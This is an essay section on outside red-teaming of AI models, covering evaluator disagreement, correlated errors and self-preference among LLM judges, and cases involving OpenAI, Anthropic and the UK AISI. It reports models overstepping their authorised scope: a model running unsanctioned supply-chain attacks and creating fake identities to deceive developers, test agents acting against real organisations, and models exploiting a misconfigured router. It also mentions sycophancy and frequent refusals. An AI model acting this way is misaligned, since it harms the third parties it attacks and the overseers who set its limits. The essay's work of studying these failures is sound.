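Real testers of the same kind differ more than the invented insiders do. For *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. The evaluators detected 93 problems in total, of which 20% were detected by all four and 46% were each detected by only one. People who evaluate the same system in the same way list different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect.

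According to the Userfocus article *If I mentioned the 'observer effect' in usability testing*, each evaluator found about half the problems. If each had had an even chance of finding any given problem, about 7% of the 93 problems would have been found by all four evaluators and about 27% by only one. Both actual figures are higher, as Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning would predict if some problems were obvious and others very hard to see.

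Experienced evaluators still report different problems after watching the same sessions. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave 19 experienced professionals recordings of sessions with five users. Nine watched sessions led by a moderator, and each reported on average 33% of the problems that the nine found between them. For problems that at least one of the nine thought serious or critical, the figure was 50%. The ten who watched sessions without a moderator did about the same or slightly worse. For 24% of the problems that several people in the first group reported, one person called the problem critical and another called it minor.

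Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 results from earlier studies. The usual measure of agreement is the number of problems that two evaluators both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. The median was 27% overall and 59% in the nine results where evaluators had watched the same users. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because evaluators watch different users, who run into different problems. In the study with the least agreement, four teams reported 162 problems in a calendar program, only one of which appeared in all four teams' reports.

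This weakens a common argument for outsiders. If a company with one expert adds a novice and finds ten new problems, it may credit the novice's fresh view, but a second expert might have found ten more too. In simulations reported in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, adding a second evaluator raised the number of severe problems found by 34%. The argument requires a novice to add more than another expert would, and a study with only one expert cannot measure that.

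All these figures depend on how researchers decide whether two reports describe the same problem. One tester might write that the travel chatbot ignores wheelchair users, and another might write that its route to a particular station ends at a flight of stairs. If a researcher counts these as one problem, the second tester seems to have added nothing.

In 2008, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and then match the problems they found, first individually and then in teams. Ten specialists matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was similar, at about 40%, whoever did the matching. But individuals, teams and specialists disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same, and Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that a correct matching may not exist. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), they gave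 52 novices one set of problem descriptions and four ways of matching them. The techniques produced different groups and different numbers of apparently unique problems.

Small differences in how researchers match problem reports can greatly change the estimate of how many problems remain. Suppose two testers each report ten problems, and two researchers compare the same reports. A strict researcher finds two matches and counts 18 different problems, while a lenient one finds six and counts 14. Nielsen and Landauer's two-tester method then gives an estimate of 50 problems in the whole product from the strict count and about 17 from the lenient count. The strict researcher would keep testing, while the lenient one would probably stop.

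Working together on the matching may not improve it. *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) reports that novices who merged their lists together deferred to one another too easily and ended up with fewer problems and exaggerated severity ratings. In *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), 45 novices did no better or worse with a partner than alone. It would be safer for a company comparing kinds of tester to set the matching rule in advance and hide who wrote each report.

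### When the testers are AI models

An AI company can add testers almost without limit by running a model again, so a low p hardly matters. A program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a failure on each run has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once in 1,000 independent runs. But more runs won't reveal a failure that the program never tries to trigger. A company using a team of models therefore needs to know whether they have different blind spots, and recent evidence on their mistakes is discouraging.

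*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced agreement a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different developers. If that pattern continues, models will share a larger proportion of their mistakes as they become more accurate.

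The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of all comparisons in which at least one is wrong.

Shared mistakes also appear in more specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3% right. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

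The last two figures show why it matters how a company combines its testers' results. Judges often vote, so a correct minority loses, but a red team does not have to work that way. If one model in fifteen reports that the travel chatbot has sent a wheelchair user to a flight of stairs, the company can check the report, whatever the other fourteen found. Several models might therefore be more useful for eliciting failures than for recognising them, provided someone can tell a good report from a false alarm. However, these studies measured how models answer questions, not how well they find faults in another system, so they are only indirect evidence about automated red teams. Simulated users may also be too similar to one another, since the simulated patients in the Oxford trial behaved much more alike than real people did.

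### How many opinions a panel of judges is worth

There is more direct evidence about models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

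The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The panel scored 72.0% on this task, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different families, and a panel with one judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

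Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items. This comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators gave. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, so the results could not reveal a shared blind spot. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, but ten colleagues with the same training might share more errors. Some items also have no clear answer, although the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

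A panel can be worth having even when its members overlap heavily. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, some from the same model family, that checked labels for online shopping. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, close to Kohli's figure, but it beat every individual judge. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, a much wider gap than Kohli found, so using different families did help on this task. A company can't tell in advance whether different families will help on its own task, but it can measure the correlation on items with known answers before paying for more judges.

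### Models that judge their own answers

A judge may also have written some of the answers it is marking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, without being told which model had written each one.

A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in reviewing earlier work, simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality. Ansari and colleagues avoided this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

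self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places better than the others did. All eight favoured themselves, including some whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Removing the list of grading criteria did not eliminate the bias, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by less than a tenth of a place. In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large.

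The models evidently favour their own work even when it carries no name. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several explanations for this bias. On medical and coding tasks, the bias grew with the length of the answer, and on coding tasks it was stronger when a judge correctly identified an answer as its own. Familiar wording did not fully explain the bias, because some remained when the researchers compared answers that were equally predictable to the judge.

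Another, simpler explanation may be that a model repeats its own mistakes when it acts as judge. If its training data describes every metro station with a lift as wheelchair accessible, it will put that mistake into a route and then approve the route. The engineer with the list of lifts made the same error. Ansari and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish repeated mistakes from a preference for familiar style, and since no doctors ranked the answers, it cannot show which judge was right in any particular case. But it is very unlikely that all eight models judged their own answers better than the other seven did.

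Using another company's model as the judge avoids direct self-preference but leaves the errors that both models share. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the judge overrated less accurate models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and tested model against known correct answers. For the travel chatbot, that means having someone who knows the stations check a sample of the routes the judge has passed.

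## Does bringing in outsiders uncover what builders missed?

Bringing in outsiders is the usual remedy for builders' blind spots, and OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its major models since 2022. To learn whether the remedy works, we have to compare what outsiders found with what the builders already knew. Only a few published cases allow this comparison, and in most of them outsiders and builders largely agreed.

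### How OpenAI chooses outsiders and what it lets them see

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe their own company's practice in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Employees first decide which risks matter most, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is supposed to do better. They then recruit outsiders to suit those priorities. For GPT-4 the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3 they were mainly misinformation and bias.

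Outsiders can add to the builders' list once they start, but the builders choose whom to invite before then, and they may leave out the people who would notice what the list is missing. If the travel chatbot's engineers never think of wheelchairs, they are unlikely to recruit a wheelchair user who would point out the omission.

OpenAI also decides which version outsiders see. Testers given an early version without safeguards can see what the model can do at its most dangerous, though the faults they find may be gone by launch. Testing the finished product shows how it behaves for users, but only after they already have it. Feffer and colleagues found that the time outsiders get also varies widely.

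The outsiders usually record each prompt and reply, along with a category, a risk level and the reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the reply breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. So the builders set the initial scope and make the final decision about what counts as a failure.

Outsiders have still found real faults this way. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4o's speech mode would sometimes imitate the user's own voice, which is alarming and could help a fraudster. Others found that harmless-sounding descriptions could get sexually explicit pictures past DALL-E's defences, which OpenAI strengthened before release. But Ahmad and colleagues did not compare the outsiders with an internal team given the same hours, so these examples do not show that employees would have missed the faults.

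Public events give outsiders even less influence over the scope. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three such events. The researchers object that the public gets to evaluate systems companies have already built, but not to shape those still in development. A wheelchair user who had joined while the engineers were deciding what "accessible" meant could have prevented the fault with the lifts with one comment.

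Companies have other ways to involve outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models, often before release. Rival companies can test each other's models. A company can also keep a permanent channel for anyone to report flaws. The table shows which of the four steps in finding and fixing a failure each arrangement seems best able to repair.

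| Arrangement | Trying the right input | Making the failure happen | Recognising it | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts the company invites | Within the company's priorities | Yes | Yes, in their own subject | No, the company decides |
| Government institute | Mainly for severe risks | Yes, given special access | Yes, for those risks | Partly, by publishing |
| Rival company | Where its tests differ from the builder's | Yes | Yes, by its own standards | Partly, by publishing |
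| Public event | Within the organisers' task | Sometimes | Yes, where participants know the subject | No, the company decides |
| Open flaw reporting | Yes, through ordinary use | It has already happened | Unless the user cannot tell | Only if someone must respond |

The last column is the weakest. OpenAI could have overruled the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o's flattery just as easily if they had worked for another firm. An outsider who can publish has more influence, because the company then has to explain in public why it went ahead.

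### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to allow the tests.

Anthropic's tests did not find any of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

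OpenAI (2025) responded that it had already found that its reasoning models were the strongest, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. It saw some value in tests on subjects it had not emphasised, such as spirituality, whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which it described as extra confirmation that its models behave well in unusual situations. It did not say that these tests had revealed a failure it had missed.

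By OpenAI's account, the outsiders mostly told it what it already knew. But OpenAI, like Hotmail's team, said so only after seeing the results. Sharing a research priority is also only loose agreement, since OpenAI had already researched sycophancy and still released a sycophantic model.

The exercise also showed that a test designed for one model can work poorly on another. To check whether a model keeps to its instructions when a user pushes against them, OpenAI took messages that human red-teamers had written for particular OpenAI models and replayed them to Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had expected because the red-teamers had aimed the messages at its own models' weaknesses. A red-teamer who could adapt to Claude's replies might have found different weaknesses that a replay had little chance of exposing.

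Outsiders also judge a system by their own standards. When OpenAI tested Claude models on questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI counted this partly in their favour, because the refusals seemed to reflect the models' uncertainty, and partly against them, because frequent refusals make a model less useful. In one set of attacks on the models' safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. A builder receiving a rival's results therefore has to work out whether the rival found a fault, disagreed about what a good answer is, or marked the answer wrongly.

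OpenAI warned that each company's familiarity with its own models made fair comparison difficult. The companies also worked on similar problems with similar methods, so they were not complete outsiders to each other's work. The exercise is better evidence of what one expert laboratory adds to another's testing than of what a traveller or a patient would add.

### Where outsiders disagreed with OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra

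OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

AISI had tested Astra on a narrower question before the release. Several AI systems had recently attacked real organisations when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. To see whether Astra would do the same, AISI used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so nothing real could be harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did. For instance, it created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers. The figure in the title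 of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, is the share of simulations in which Astra attacked a target through software the target depends on.

Both results can be right. OpenAI's coding figure covers ordinary programming work, while AISI tested situations where the model already had permission to attack something. A model could become more careful in the first setting and less careful in the second. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so its figure does not measure how often the public version would succeed. Still, a customer who knew only that Astra respected its limits better than Sol would have had the wrong idea about this kind of task.

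People inside OpenAI could have imagined this risk too, since the company had recently dealt with an incident in which one of its systems exploited Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The two sides probably disagreed more because they chose different situations to test than because one of them was outside the company. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the tests' limits and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

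Outsiders have also overturned more general assurances. In February 2026, AISI announced that it could get round the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems.

### Where outsiders agreed with OpenAI

The results of outside tests of Astra's hacking ability were consistent with OpenAI's own. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is a "Critical" cyber risk if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold after the model had, among other things, broken out of a web browser's protections and taken control of a hardened operating system.

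Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on its test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The designers had not deliberately left any way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. The test corresponds to the second condition, since the models received a goal and had to work out the attack themselves.

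This agreement is useful because the three organisations used different tests. It is weaker evidence about whether outsiders would catch a company playing down a danger. The Critical rating obliges OpenAI to pay for strict safeguards, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the danger, unless it thought a frightening model would attract customers. A better test of outside checking would be a case where the company had rated its model safe and stood to lose money if that rating was wrong.

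All three organisations also employ security experts. They may agree about hacking and all overlook what happens when an ordinary user gives the model a vague instruction.

### Outsiders can miss faults in their own tests

Outside testers are builders too, and they can miss mistakes in the tests they build. AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a mistake in the router's settings still let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, which AISI had intended them to do. The reviewers may never have had a chance to see the mistake, because a design review doesn't necessarily include checking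 every setting.

The error makes the result somewhat less impressive, though the models still had to do original security research to get from those machines to full control. AISI listed other differences from a real attack: the network was small and had no human defenders, and one of Windows's standard protections was off. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). So experts from outside the company misjudged how well a system would do, much as Høegh's developers misjudged their users.

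An earlier mistake had worse consequences. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

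The agents' instructions listed which simulated networks to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. But according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. The purpose of the connection was presumably obvious to the people who designed the test. This looks like the curse of knowledge in an outside tester, although AISI's staff may simply have trusted the models to stay away from real targets.

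An outsider's test can therefore fail for the same reasons as a builder's product. AISI's openness about both mistakes makes its results more credible, because readers can judge how much the errors matter. Companies should want the same information about test setup in any outside report.

### Fresh eyes and freedom from conflict of interest

Companies bring in outsiders for two reasons that are easy to confuse. They want people who do not share the builders' assumptions, and they want people without a conflict of interest, who gain nothing by hiding or inventing a fault. Ahmad and colleagues want red-teamers who meet both conditions, but many people meet only one.

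An engineer from another department may never have used the travel chatbot, but their salary comes from the company that built it. A firm on its first contract is new to the product but may hope for a second, like the hired testers in *Organization Matters* who stopped an attack when managers objected. AISI does not depend on fees from AI companies, but it needs their cooperation to see models before release. It has also tested OpenAI's models repeatedly since 2024 and knows them well. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each could gain from embarrassing a competitor, but each knew that the other was about to publish its findings too.

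Outside experts can have private interests too. Ahmad and colleagues worry that people who test a model early get a head start in their research or business. A researcher who hopes for early access to the next model may hesitate to report an unwelcome finding.

A fresh perspective helps at the beginning of the process, when somebody has to try an input that the builders would not. Independence mainly helps at the end, when somebody has to report a fault and press the company to act. A completely independent auditor will still certify the travel chatbot in good faith if they believe that a station with a lift must be accessible.

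The right contract can keep an auditor independent for years, but auditors lose their fresh perspective as they keep testing the same product. In Birch and colleagues' experiment, having seen a question before was enough to bias people. A returning red-teamer has seen more than that, including the product's menus, the company's categories of harm and the faults it rewarded last time. By the third campaign, the red-teamer may know what a good report looks like and stop writing down anything that doesn't resemble one. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens to people who test AI.

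Outsiders' findings also go out of date. OpenAI turns red-teamers' prompts into automated tests for later models, which takes little effort and stops old faults from returning. But developers can also train a model to pass such tests, so a good score may show only that it has learned to handle earlier attacks. OpenAI trained Astra partly against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and measured the result partly with GPT-Red's evaluations. Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks in one group of these evaluations, leaving almost no failures for that group to detect.

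In OpenAI's tests of fixed attacks on the safeguards, half of the prompts came from an attacker whose work had not been used to train Astra. The company also had an outside firm, Gray Swan, run its own tests. Both measures help automated testing in the way a new tester helps a human team, though an automated attacker built by the same company may still produce some of the same kinds of attacks as the one used in training.

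### Letting anyone report a flaw

Inviting a few outsiders leaves out most of the people who will run into a fault. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies should borrow the system that software companies use for reporting security flaws. They propose a standard report form, programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a way to pass reports on to other companies, because a flaw in one model often affects others. The month after the paper appeared, people complained that GPT-4o flattered its users, and a programme that accepted only security holes would have had no obvious place for those complaints.

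Longpre and colleagues' argument is strongest for faults that somebody has already found. Microsoft might have acted on complaints about Bing from users in India before the public preview if it had had a proper form and someone responsible for reading it. They propose such a channel but do not report a trial that compares companies with and without one.

Companies would have to pay people to read the reports. Suppose a company receives 10,000 a month, and 2% describe a real fault it did not know about. At fifteen minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, which is the work of about sixteen full-time employees. The company would find 200 new faults, at 12.5 hours per fault. That is about twice as long per problem as the HP-VUE user test took, but the reports would include rare faults that six test users would almost never encounter. If only 0.1% of the reports described a new fault,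 finding each one would take 250 hours, and few companies would keep reading them.

A company can reduce noise in the reports it receives by asking for evidence that a fault recurs, as the 2024 contest at DEF CON did. But a traveller stuck underground can't repeat a request fifty times to calculate a failure rate. Requiring such evidence would favour professional testers and turn away the users whose reports the channel was meant to collect. It would be better to ask users only for the conversation and what happened next, then have the company's staff try to reproduce the fault.

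Secrecy is a more serious objection for some faults than for others. Ahmad and colleagues point out that criminals can use a newly discovered way round a model's safeguards as soon as it becomes known. Companies would have to keep such reports private until they had a fix, and sharing them with other companies would make a leak more likely. That concern hardly applies to a report of a wrong metro route. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the security industry's rules for disclosing flaws could work for AI safeguards.

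### What the law requires

Companies bring in most outside testers by choice. The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful ones to carry out adversarial testing, but it lets them use their own staff. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

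In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share red-teaming results with the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law signed later that year requires the largest developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. In September 2025, the UK's AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

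These rules focus more on whether evaluators are independent than on whether they bring a fresh perspective. A company could satisfy an outside-evaluation rule by hiring the same firm every year to look for the same severe risks. That might well catch a company hiding a dangerous ability, but it wouldn't help the wheelchair user.

### Cheaper measures

Watching ordinary users is the best-supported method. In Høegh's study, just five users revealed many problems the developers had not listed, and in the Oxford trial neither exam questions nor simulated patients could replace real people. That trial was large because it measured how often people succeeded, but a company that only wants to find common failures can start with far fewer participants. If the product is a chatbot, the company should also pay someone who knows the subject to read the conversations, because users often don't notice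 wrong answers.

Written forecasts take less effort, because engineers need only an afternoon to list the failures they expect. Høegh's results show that such a list can reveal how much developers overlook, but not that writing one makes anyone better at finding faults. The main benefit is that nobody can later claim to have expected every failure. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each sealed a list before exchanging models in 2025, each could have counted how many of the other's findings were missing from its own list.

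A list also helps a company decide whether its outsiders are worth the money. Suppose outsiders report 30 faults that are missing from the engineers' list. If a second group of the company's engineers would have reported 25 in the same hours, the outsiders found only five more than colleagues would have. The outsiders may still be the better choice if they find faults that no engineer would, for the same reason that mixed teams can beat teams of the best individuals.

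Bringing in new testers for each round is sensible, but the evidence for it is only indirect. The experiments on familiarity suggest that people new to a text are better at noticing unclear wording, but nobody has compared a rotating AI red team with a permanent one. Rotation also means losing skilled testers, which matters when a failure takes persistence to trigger. A company could keep its experienced red-teamers to look for those failures and add a few newcomers each round, who would use the product for something they need before anyone explains how it works.

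The travel company could do all of this in about a week. On Monday the engineers would write down what they expect to go wrong. Over the next three days, ten people who had never seen the chatbot, including two wheelchair users, would plan trips they intended to take, and someone who works at the stations would read the conversations. On Friday the engineers would compare the results with their list and assign each new fault to a named person with the authority to delay the launch until it was fixed.
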